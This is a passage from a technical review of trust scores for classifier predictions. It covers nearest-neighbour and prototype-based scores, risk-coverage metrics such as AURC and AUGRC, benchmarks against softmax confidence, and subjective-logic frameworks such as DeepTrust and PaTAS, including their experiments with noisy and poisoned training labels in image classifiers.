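A new animal measures (5, 5), and the classifier predicts "cat". The nearest core cat is at (2, 2), a distance of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, and the nearest core dog is at (6, 6), a distance of √2 = 1.41. The trust score is 1.41 / 4.24 = 0.33, a clear sign that the prediction may be wrong. The score would have been 3 if the classifier had predicted "dog". Filtering removed the odd cat at (6, 5), which is only 1 unit from the new animal. Without filtering, the "cat" prediction would have scored 1.41.

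The ratio does not reflect how large the distances are. An input 1 unit from the cats and 3 from the dogs scores the same as one 100 units from the cats and 300 from the dogs, although the second input resembles nothing in the training data.

A developer can measure the distances between images using features, the values that an inner layer of the network computes, instead of raw pixels. A small shift of the camera can produce a large pixel distance between two photographs of the same scene.

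### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues compares the network with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class for an input. Given enough training data, the network agrees with this classifier, with high probability, when the score is sufficiently far above 1, and disagrees when it is sufficiently far below 1. A margin γ sets the required distance from 1. If γ is 0.1 and the estimation error is negligible, scores above 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 imply agreement and scores below 0.9 imply disagreement. The theorem gives no guarantee for scores in between.

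A classifier can agree with the best classifier and still be wrong. If 60% of the animals with certain measurements are cats, the best classifier calls all of them cats and is wrong about the other 40%. A high trust score would not reveal any of those errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the theorem as detecting unreasonable decisions, not misclassifications.

The theorem also needs several assumptions:

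- Most examples of each class lie on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the data. The rest are noise, and their share is smaller than α.
- The density of examples changes in a regular way near the edge of each core, and every class occurs.
- If an input's distance to the core of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the core of another, the closer class is the more probable one.

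If the true cores were available, the conclusion would follow immediately from the last assumption. The proof shows that cores can be estimated accurately enough from a finite sample. Whether closeness tracks probability depends on the data and on how the developer measures distance, so it can't be established by the theorem.

"Enough training data" can also be a very large amount. The bound on the estimation error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the surface. Halving the bound therefore takes at least 4^d times as many examples, or 16 times as many for a two-dimensional surface and about a million times as many for a ten-dimensional one.

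### Where the neighbours help

Jiang and colleagues tested their trust score on five small standard datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression as the classifier on each. They found that the score was better than the classifier's confidence at identifying right and wrong answers. They then trained a neural network on handwritten digits for increasing lengths of time. The trust score still did better than confidence, but its advantage shrank as the network's accuracy rose.

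The results were weaker for larger image collections. On CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 93.6%, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence, whichever layer supplied the features. They call the result on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, "essentially a negative result". A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has many more rival classes and only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the neighbours are sparser. High accuracy can't explain this result, because the network got only 70.5% of CIFAR-100 right. They also skipped the filtering on the large collections to save time. This sets α to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments.

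Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the score again in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, along with their own method, NeighborAgg. The table gives the AUC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Nearest-neighbour trust score | NeighborAgg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letter recognition | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
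| Letter recognition | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Satellite data | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Satellite data | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Satellite data | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Credit-card defaults | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Credit-card defaults | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Credit-card defaults | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |
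| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Neural network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Neural network | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

Confidence beats the nearest-neighbour trust score in six of the nine tests on tabular data, so the original finding doesn't hold everywhere. The trust score's largest advantage is on letters with logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes and so misses information that the neighbours contain. A random forest can use that information, and its confidence ranks the answers better than the trust score does. On credit-card defaults, the neighbours don't help with any of the classifiers, probably because customers with similar records often differ in whether they pay.

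NeighborAgg learns how much weight to give the neighbours. For a new input, it finds the K nearest training examples in every class and converts each distance into a similarity, exp(−distance). A small neural network combines these similarities with the classifier's own probabilities and outputs a new probability for each class. The trust score is the new probability of the class the classifier chose. In one illustration, a confidence of 0.4 becomes a score of 0.6 because the neighbours support the answer.

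On the satellite data, Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 between the weights on the neighbours and the weights on the classifier's output, so the method relied more on the classifier when a class's neighbours were uninformative. NeighborAgg has a higher average AUC than confidence in all twelve tests, though its lead on the clothing data is about the size of the variation between runs. Part of the advantage could come from the extra labelled data used to train the small network. But on seven tabular datasets, the full method beat a version trained on the classifier's output alone, so the neighbours also contribute.

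### Recognisable features and typical examples

Ghobrial and colleagues replace the training examples with features that a person can name. Their score for the detection of a person is

TS = Σ β × a × R, summed over the features,

where R is the overlap between the detection and a face, palm or pair of legs found by a separate detector. The switch a is 1 if the overlap reaches 70% and 0 otherwise, and β is a weight, which they set to 1 for every feature.

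The score's performance depended heavily on which features it used. With faces alone, it did worse than confidence on F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted detections that are right) with recall (the share of real people found). It did better than confidence only once legs were included. With all three features, precision rose by about 40% when the confidence cut-off was low and not at all when it was high. The average gain was about 20%.

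This pattern suggests that the score mostly removes detections that a stricter cut-off on confidence would also have removed. The score filters detections that have already passed the confidence cut-off, so an improvement over that cut-off alone doesn't show that the score ranks detections better than confidence does. The legs detector is not very independent evidence either, because Ghobrial and colleagues trained it on the lower halves of boxes labelled "person". The advantage of the method is that a user can see the reason for a score and discount a low one if a table hides the person's legs.

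A score attached to detections can't flag a person the network missed. To catch these misses, Ghobrial and colleagues add up the areas of all detections below the confidence cut-off. A large total suggests that the image contains something the network detected with too little confidence to report. This improved the precision of finding images with missed people by about 5% on average.

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, compare an input with a typical example of its predicted class, but they create that example instead of looking for it in the training data. Starting from the input x, a program searches for a change Δx that minimises

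loss(x + Δx, predicted class) + λ Σ |Δxᵢ|.

The loss falls as the network's confidence in its predicted class rises, and the second term keeps most pixels unchanged. After up to 10,000 steps, the altered image should be close to the nearest mode of the class, a point around which its training examples cluster. The score is the cosine similarity between the network's features for the original and altered images. For example, features of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give a score of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the altered image had features (5, 0) instead, the score would be 0.60, which would suggest that the original was far from typical.

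Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, this one ignores the rival classes. Harikumar and Rana expect large networks to form tight, well-separated clusters, so only the nearest cluster should matter. They also argue that imperfections in the network's weights distort an angle less than confidence. Their proof assumes noise of the same size in both, which may not hold in a real network. They report that the score is less effective with small networks and takes up to several seconds per image, which is too slow for real-time use.

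### Accepting and rejecting answers

To compare such scores, a tester sorts the test answers from the highest score to the lowest and accepts them one at a time. The share accepted so far is the coverage, and the error rate among the accepted answers is the selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. With a good score, the curve stays low until coverage is high. The method uses only the order of the scores, not their scale, so it can compare a ratio of distances with a probability.

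The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Suppose a score ranks five answers in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Answers accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The AURC, which is the average of the selective risks, is 0.197. The best possible order, with both errors last, would give 0.13. Some researchers report the difference, here 0.067, as the excess AURC.

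Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to the errors with the highest scores. If the highest-scored answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at that point, and the error raises it at every later point. Among 100 answers, this error adds about seven times as much to the AURC as an error in 50th place.

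They found a case on CIFAR-10 in which one method had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than another but a worse AURC. A few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled photographs caused this. As with the dark cells of a trust matrix, a bad result may be due more to the labels than to the network.

Their alternative is the generalised risk, in the last column of the table, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the number accepted. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, is related to accuracy and AUC by

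AUGRC = (1 − AUC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)².

In the example, the accuracy is 0.6 and five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so the AUGRC is 1/6 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12. If two answers are picked at random and the score of one is used as the cut-off, the AUGRC is the chance that the other is an error and is accepted. It runs from 0 to ½, and raising either the accuracy or the AUC always improves it. With the AUGRC, an error ranked first among 100 answers counts only about twice as much as one ranked 50th. For the invented networks A, B and C, which all had an accuracy of 75%, the AUGRC is 0.125, 0.031 and 0.088. B does much better than the others because its ranking is perfect.

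Joining the points with straight lines and then measuring the area gives 0.12, while averaging the last column of the table gives 0.16. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that the choice of method can change the result of a comparison. The difference between the methods depends on the error rate, so it matters only when the classifiers make different numbers of errors.

### How often do these scores beat plain confidence?

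For well-trained image classifiers, other scores seldom outperform the model's own confidence. The best-known evidence is a benchmark by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They tested scores from research fields that had rarely compared results, using six families of image data that included corrupted images and kinds of object missing from the training data. The table shows the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for confidence and for three methods that learn a score during training.

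| Score | Wildlife photographs | Tissue images, familiar hospitals | Tissue images, new hospital | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 62.3 | 10.1 | 143 | 5.62 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 5.0 | 132 | 5.32 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 4.1 | 218 | 5.39 |
| DeVries and Taylor's method | 95.8 | 33.8 | 282 | 5.22 |

DeepGamblers had the best result on tissue from the hospitals that supplied the training images, but did worse than confidence on tissue from a new hospital. All three methods did slightly better than confidence on CIFAR-10 and much worse on wildlife images. No published method did better than confidence across the whole range of tests. The main exceptions were images of entirely new kinds, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, where other scores often did better.

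The benchmark didn't include the nearest-neighbour trust score, so its results are only indirect evidence against that score. The most similar method it tested was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how the features vary. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, this distance had a worse AURC than confidence in the same type of network (21.4 compared with 14.2).

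The exact ranking of the scores also depends on the measure. Traub and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original comparison, repeated it with the AUGRC, and the top three of 13 scores changed on five of the six datasets.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. When one logit is about 17 or more above all the others, the usual 32-bit precision rounds the confidence to exactly 1. In a very accurate network this happens so often that many answers tie for the highest confidence. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUC of confidence was 0.949 at 64-bit precision, 0.859 at 32-bit and 0.693 at 16-bit. A new score could therefore beat confidence only because the tester stored confidence at too low a precision. Higher precision or temperature scaling largely avoids the problem.

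Results also depend on how the score is calculated from the network's output. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) compares several scores for CLIP, an image-and-text model like OpenCLIP. On photographs of flowers, their AUCs ranged from 0.690 for an "energy" score, which uses the raw logits, to 0.858 for DOCTOR, which uses all the softmax probabilities. A new method would therefore look much better compared with the energy score than with DOCTOR.

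A more basic problem with the results for TRUST is that the main table doesn't compare it with the plain confidence of the same networks. Harikumar and Rana report an AURC of 0.011 for TRUST on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, well below the 0.024 of a method based on dropout, which averages many runs with parts of the network switched off. Their best result is 0.006, for a network with 94.4% accuracy that they trained to keep its logits small. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, a different network with 94.4% accuracy also had an AURC of about 0.006, using only its confidence.

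*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones based on the softmax. It also cites a benchmark on medical images in which no score was best in every setting.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each image's features to the centre of its predicted class. This distance detected errors with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence. Combining the distance with confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax shares are spread, gave an AUC of 0.881, lower than confidence alone. The rule for combining them was trained on data containing only 76 errors, and it was trained to estimate the chance of an error rather than to rank the answers.

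Gogulapati also asked how many answers a user could accept with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% are wrong. A cut-off qualified only if an upper limit on its error rate, calculated from labelled images, was no higher than 5%. The limits had to hold with 95% confidence for 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size at once. Even a cut-off that let no errors through therefore had to accept at least 171 labelled images to qualify. With 250 labelled images, no cut-off qualified for either the distance or the three-way combination. With 1,000, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the combination 80.6%, and in each case about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. The experiment used one network and clean images, and its distance is simpler than that of Jiang and colleagues because it ignores the other classes.

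In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) suggest that a network's confidence and a distance in its feature space measure much the same thing. Training teaches the network to separate the classes, so its confidence already reflects how clearly an input falls on one side of the boundary between them. In their tests, comparing an input with its predicted class instead of with all the training data raised the AUC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

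Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, which contain most of the differences between classes. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class, counting only examples that the network classified correctly. It then combines this distance with confidence, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images. Across 385 combinations of network and altered or unusual images, CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382, measured by excess AURC. Matching confidence is fairly easy, though, because a weight close to 1 makes the combined score nearly the same as confidence.

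The gains were largest where confidence ranked answers poorly. When Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same network, CANARY added 0.42 percentage points of AUC to the version whose confidence ranked answers worse and 0.08 to the other. The same pattern could explain why results on CIFAR-10 disagree. Neighbours helped in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, where confidence had an AUC of only 0.837, but distance didn't help Gogulapati's network, where confidence had an AUC of 0.923. A developer can measure the AUC of confidence on validation images before deciding whether to add a second score.

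## Trust expressed as belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Some researchers reject single-number trust scores and split trust into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, because a single number cannot distinguish strong evidence that a classifier is unreliable from a lack of evidence. Suppose one classifier got 50 of 100 night-time photographs right, and nobody has tested another at night. A trust score of 0.5 would be reasonable for both, but a user should stop using the first and test the second.

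The split into belief, disbelief and uncertainty comes from subjective logic, a calculus Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. It borrows from Dempster-Shafer theory, an earlier mathematical theory of evidence.

### Subjective opinions

A subjective opinion about a statement has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. The first three sum to one. Uncertainty stands for missing evidence, and the base rate is the probability that the statement is true before any evidence comes in. When someone needs a single probability, the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the statement's favour:

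projected probability P = b + a × u

In the tutorial *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2016) gives an example with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and base rate 0.9. The projected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty, or 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, it would be 0.60.

Opinions can come from counting. With r pieces of evidence for the statement and s against it,

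b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

The constant W, usually 2, sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The table applies this to the statement "the classifier will get a night-time photograph right", with a base rate of 0.5.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 right, 1 wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
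| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 60 right, 20 wrong | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The top three rows have the same projected probability and very different opinions.

Statisticians can write the same information as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of an unknown proportion, with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. Its mean is the projected probability, and its standard deviation falls from 0.14 for 6 right and 2 wrong to 0.05 for 60 right and 20 wrong. So an opinion based on counts is an ordinary estimate of a proportion in different notation, and its projected probability is the share of such photographs that the classifier can be expected to get right.

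### Discounting and fusion

Subjective logic also has rules for combining opinions. Discounting weakens an opinion that comes from a source you don't fully trust. Suppose a colleague tested the classifier on eight photographs and reports the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), listing belief, disbelief and uncertainty in that order. Your opinion of the colleague is (0.8, 0, 0.2) with a base rate of 0.5, which projects to 0.9. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, a system for tracing trust through a neural network, multiply the reported belief and disbelief by this projected probability and move the rest to uncertainty:

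(0.9 × 0.6, 0.9 × 0.2, remainder) = (0.54, 0.18, 0.28).

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives a stricter rule, which multiplies only by your belief in the colleague and yields (0.48, 0.16, 0.36). The rules differ most for a complete stranger, for whom your opinion is (0, 0, 1). You learn nothing from the stranger's report under the stricter rule, but accept half of it under the rule in PaTAS. Under both rules, a report from someone you fully distrust leaves you uncertain rather than making you believe the opposite.

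Fusion merges several opinions about the same statement. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence behind the opinions, while averaging fusion averages that evidence.

| Opinion | Right | Wrong | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First tester | 6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second tester | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative fusion | 7 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
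| Averaging fusion | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cumulative fusion is right if the testers used different photographs. Averaging suits observers who assessed the same evidence but may have interpreted it differently (*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, 2007). If one observer has no evidence, cumulative fusion ignores that observer's opinion, while averaging lets it dilute the opinion of someone who has plenty.

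An opinion with no uncertainty represents infinite evidence (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018). *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* corrects earlier fusion formulas that divided by zero when several such opinions were combined with a less certain one. In the corrected version, the less certain opinion has no effect on the result. Describing a dataset as (1, 0, 0) is therefore a very strong claim, which both DeepTrust and PaTAS make in many of their experiments.

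The standard rules for discounting and fusion are not clearly the best ones. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) presents alternatives and reports that some of them estimated the true values significantly better.

### DeepTrust

Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, applied subjective logic to whole networks. Their framework, DeepTrust, derives an opinion about the trained network, starting from an opinion about each training example.

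A neuron in an ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. DeepTrust does a parallel calculation on opinions. It assigns each weight an opinion, which starts as fully uncertain. It multiplies the opinions of each input and its weight, using the rule for "both statements are true", then combines the results by averaging fusion instead of addition. This forward calculation carries the opinion about the data to the last layer.

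DeepTrust then uses the labels in a second calculation. An output that is close enough to its label counts as positive evidence, and any other output counts as negative evidence. DeepTrust turns these counts into an opinion, multiplies it by the opinion of the labels and fuses the result with the opinion from the forward pass. The network's opinion is the average of its output neurons' opinions, and its trustworthiness is the projected probability of that average opinion.

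Cheng and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits by randomly altering a share of the training labels. They gave examples with altered labels the opinion (0, 0, 1) and the rest (1, 0, 0). They used two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and one with two hidden layers of 500 each.

| Labels altered | Accuracy, one layer | Trust, one layer | Accuracy, two layers | Trust, two layers |
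| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90.3% | 0.785 | 91.0% | 0.675 |
| 10% | 81.2% | 0.607 | 80.7% | 0.447 |
| 20% | 71.8% | 0.500 | 73.5% | 0.303 |
| 50% | 52.6% | 0.500 | 53.2% | 0.251 |
| 100% | 36.1% | 0.500 | 37.2% | 0.251 |

They conclude that trust need not follow accuracy, and that a developer choosing between two equally accurate networks should prefer the more trusted one. The results in the table cast doubt on this. As the share of altered labels rose from 20% to 100%, the network with one hidden layer lost half its accuracy, but its trust score stayed the same. The two networks were about equally accurate at every level of damage, so these results give no evidence that the more trusted one would serve a user better. On badly damaged data, trust settled at almost exactly one half with one hidden layer and one quarter with two, which suggests that the extra layer of multiplication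 halved the score.

Another experiment used two tiny networks that learned the logical function OR, and changed only the opinion attached to the training data. Full belief led to high trust, and full disbelief led to no trust. Full uncertainty led to more trust than an opinion split equally among belief, disbelief and uncertainty, or equally between belief and disbelief. Cheng and colleagues infer that disbelief in the data reduces trust most, and that some belief can emerge even from completely uncertain data, which is the "hope" in their title.

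Much of this follows from the multiplication rule. When both base rates are 0.5, the rule is

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂.

If the network's outputs always match the labels, the opinion from counting is close to (1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the opinion for fully uncertain labels gives a belief of 1/3 and no disbelief. Multiplying it by the opinion for fully disbelieved labels gives a disbelief of 1, however well the network performs. The networks were given the same examples each time, so the experiment mainly illustrates how the formula treats disbelief.

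Cheng and colleagues also applied DeepTrust to the 2016 US presidential election. A network trained on state polls predicted that Clinton would win, and DeepTrust gave this prediction a trust of 0.21. Another network, which also had information on voters' race, sex, education and income, predicted that Trump would win, and DeepTrust gave that prediction 0.50. Cheng and colleagues suggest that DeepTrust could have raised an alarm about the forecasts, but they calculated each network's opinion by comparing its outputs with the real election result, which nobody had before the vote.

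### Convolutional networks

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures*, extended DeepTrust to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. DeepTrust gave every weight the same opinion, whereas the extension gives each weight its own, based on its gradients, which determine how far training adjusts it. A gradient no larger than the average counts as positive evidence and a larger one as negative.

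Trust can also be used inside the network. Many convolutional networks have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. "Max-trust-pooling" keeps the most trusted value instead. If a window contains a value of 6.0 with trust 0.1 and a value of 5.3 with trust 0.4, ordinary max-pooling keeps 6.0 and max-trust-pooling keeps 5.3. On MNIST digits with noise added at unknown positions, this raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.3%, and on CIFAR-10 from 33.8% to 48.2%. On clean images it lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two.

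The accuracy gain is real, but it's doubtful that trust explains it. When the noise was unknown, the method based its opinion about each pixel on the pixel's brightness. A pixel of brightness 0.9 got belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, and a black pixel got uncertainty 1. Swapping black and white would reverse these opinions without making any pixel more or less reliable. The new pooling may simply favour bright regions, which helps when the digits are white on black.

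In a test of data quality, they calculated trust from the gradients of a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Trust averaged 0.66 for clean test images, 0.54 for mislabelled ones, and between 0.48 and 0.51 for images altered by five kinds of attack. They don't claim that the method detects attacks, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell how often it would.

In the tests, VGG16, a well-known image classifier, was less accurate than the older AlexNet but had higher trust. A modified version of DeepTrust gave VGG16 a much higher score than the new method did, so a trust value means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

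### How PaTAS works

Ouattara and colleagues argue that DeepTrust's mixture of fusion and multiplication is not algebraically consistent, and that DeepTrust specifies the backward calculation for only one layer, which leaves the extension to deep networks unclear. Base rates illustrate the first problem. Multiplying two opinions multiplies their base rates, so two base rates of 0.5 become 0.25, whereas averaging fusion averages them. The opinions for the two election predictions ended up with base rates of 0.03 and 0.01, although nobody thought either candidate's chances were that low.

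Their own system, published in November 2025 and revised by October 2026, attaches a trust node to every neuron. When the neuron multiplies an input by a weight, the trust node discounts the opinion about the input by the trust in that weight. When the neuron adds, the node uses averaging fusion. All base rates stay at 0.5.

Trust in the weights starts as fully uncertain and changes with each batch of training examples:

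1. For each neuron, the system counts how many of its incoming weights have a gradient smaller than a threshold ε. These are positive evidence, and the rest are negative. With 14 small gradients and 2 large ones, the opinion is (0.78, 0.11, 0.11).
2. It adjusts this opinion for the trust in the batch's labels. If the labels are uncertain, the gradients say little about the weights.
3. It fuses the result with the existing trust in each weight.
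4. It multiplies that by a cautious summary of the data, which takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief from the opinions of the input and the labels.

The reasoning is that if trusted data keep causing large corrections to a weight, its value is probably wrong. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are only a proxy, because the learning rate and the random choice of examples also affect them. They prove that trust in a weight converges under repeated fusion if the gradient evidence stabilizes, but the proof doesn't cover the multiplication in the last step.

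For a single prediction, the system uses only the trust nodes of the active neurons, so two inputs to the same network can get different opinions.

### Corrupted labels and patches

Ouattara and colleagues trained a small network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They damaged the features, the labels or both, and told the system which were trusted, uncertain or distrusted. The table gives the belief part of the final opinion for two values of ε.

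| Features | Labels | Trust, ε = 0.1 | Trust, ε = 0.01 | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 0.62 | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 0.15 | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 0.17 | 85% |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Distrusted | Any | 0 | 0 | 41–55% |
| Any | Distrusted | 0 | 0 | 3–4% |

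In the distrusted-label case, the "benign" and "malignant" labels were all swapped. The network reached 96–98% training accuracy on the swapped labels, so a developer without clean test data would not have noticed the problem. PaTAS reported no trust, but the labels had been declared false in its input. If the developer had declared them trusted, the gradients would have become small as the network fitted them, and small gradients under trusted labels lead to high trust.

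The two rows with 85% accuracy come from the same kind of damage. Changing the stated opinion from complete uncertainty to a mixture that includes some disbelief cut trust from 0.28 to 0.11.

These results also undermine the reason for using three numbers. Ouattara and colleagues prove that a fully trusted input never produces disbelief in the output, because discounting turns distrust of a weight into uncertainty. So although there is overwhelming evidence that the tumour network with reversed labels gives wrong answers, it gets an opinion of about (0, 0, 1), the same as a network nobody knows anything about.

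In another experiment they poisoned a third of the MNIST training images, adding a patch in the top-left corner and swapping the labels of sixes and nines. They marked the patches and the swapped labels as distrusted. The resulting network still recognised about 97% of clean sixes but only about 1% of sixes with a patch, so an ordinary test on clean images would have missed the attack.

| Patch size (pixels) | Trust for "3" | Trust for "6" | Accuracy on patched 3s | Accuracy on patched 6s |
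| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 | 0.897 | 0.577 | 78.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 0.895 | 0.576 | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.881 | 0.570 | 22.1% | 0.8% |
| 27 × 27 | 0.697 | 0.490 | 0% | 0% |

Trust was clearly lower for the poisoned digit, and such gaps reportedly remain when the system isn't given the patch locations. But the score identifies a class with suspect training data better than it measures the damage, since trust for "3" hardly changed between the two smallest patches while accuracy on patched threes fell by half.

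A test on CIFAR-10 supports its use for auditing training. A network trained on noisy labels had a trust of 0.521, compared with 0.697 for one trained on clean labels, and calculating these values required no test data.

### Unfamiliar inputs

PaTAS needs an opinion about each pixel of a new image, which Ouattara and colleagues calculate from the training set. A pixel within one standard deviation of its mean value counts entirely as positive evidence, and the negative share grows with distance beyond that. At three standard deviations, a pixel of average weight gets an opinion of roughly (0.13, 0.83, 0.04). Pixels that rarely vary, such as the black corners of MNIST images, carry more weight.

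They multiply the pooled trust in the pixels by the trust in the network and use the product to pull the network's confidence towards that of a random guess. The table gives the AUC for separating normal images from noisy or foreign ones with convolutional networks.

| Network and test | PaTAS score | Pixel opinions alone | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, noisy images | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
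| Digits, pictures of clothing | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Clothing, noisy images | 0.859 | 0.994 | 0.711 |
| Clothing, pictures of digits | 0.201 | 0.481 | 0.281 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.700 |

The pixel opinions account for almost all of the score's performance. On their own they outperform the full score in every row but the last, and on simpler networks they also outperform dedicated detectors, including distance-based ones. Ouattara and colleagues accept this conclusion and instead credit the trust nodes with the training audit and the differences between classes.

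When the clothing network was given digits, the full score was much worse than chance. Digits activate few parts of that network, and the calculation treats these short paths as more trustworthy. The paper warns against using the score for inputs like these.

The pixel opinions also depend on the images being aligned. On photographs of traffic signs, where almost any pixel can take almost any value, the AUC for detecting noise was only 0.545. A developer can predict this failure from the training images before training a network, but a check for noise would be especially important for photographs like these, taken from a moving car.

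Detecting strange inputs is also different from detecting wrong answers. On clean digits, the PaTAS score and plain confidence separated right from wrong answers equally well, with an AUC of 0.986. On a mixture of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, confidence did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.798 for PaTAS.

### Where the first opinions come from

DeepTrust assumes that whoever collected the data supplies an opinion with it, though Cheng and colleagues admit that collectors rarely do. PaTAS allows opinions based on knowledge of the data's origin, opinions estimated from the data, and complete uncertainty when there is no information. Complete uncertainty is not very informative, since Ouattara and colleagues prove that a fully uncertain input always gives a fully uncertain output, whatever the network has learned.

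Counting errors in a sample of labels gives a better-founded starting opinion than (1, 0, 0). If a developer rechecks 100 randomly chosen labels and finds 12 wrong, about the rate that relabelling found in ImageNet, the opinion is (0.86, 0.12, 0.02). Because this opinion is the same for every label, the developer would still need another method, such as confident learning, to give suspicious labels lower belief.

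### What the output means

An opinion based on counts of right and wrong answers estimates how often a classifier is right, and a tester can check the estimate on new photographs. PaTAS counts small gradients instead of right answers, so its output doesn't estimate accuracy, and Ouattara and colleagues state that it is not a probability of correctness. In the tumour experiment, changing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered trust from 0.88 to 0.62 without changing any of the network's predictions.

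Trust was more stable on MNIST, staying at 0.989 for every ε from 0.05 to 1. Updating the weights with averaging, cumulative or weighted fusion also gave nearly identical results there. Both checks used fully trusted data, where the fusion rules have little disagreement to resolve. Network depth also affects trust, so comparisons between networks with different numbers of layers use rescaled values.

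A developer can still use the output to compare networks. If two networks have the same design, settings and kind of data, lower trust in one is a reason to inspect its training labels. To decide whether a trust of 0.7 is high enough to act on a prediction, the developer would have to collect labelled cases and count how often predictions with that trust are right.

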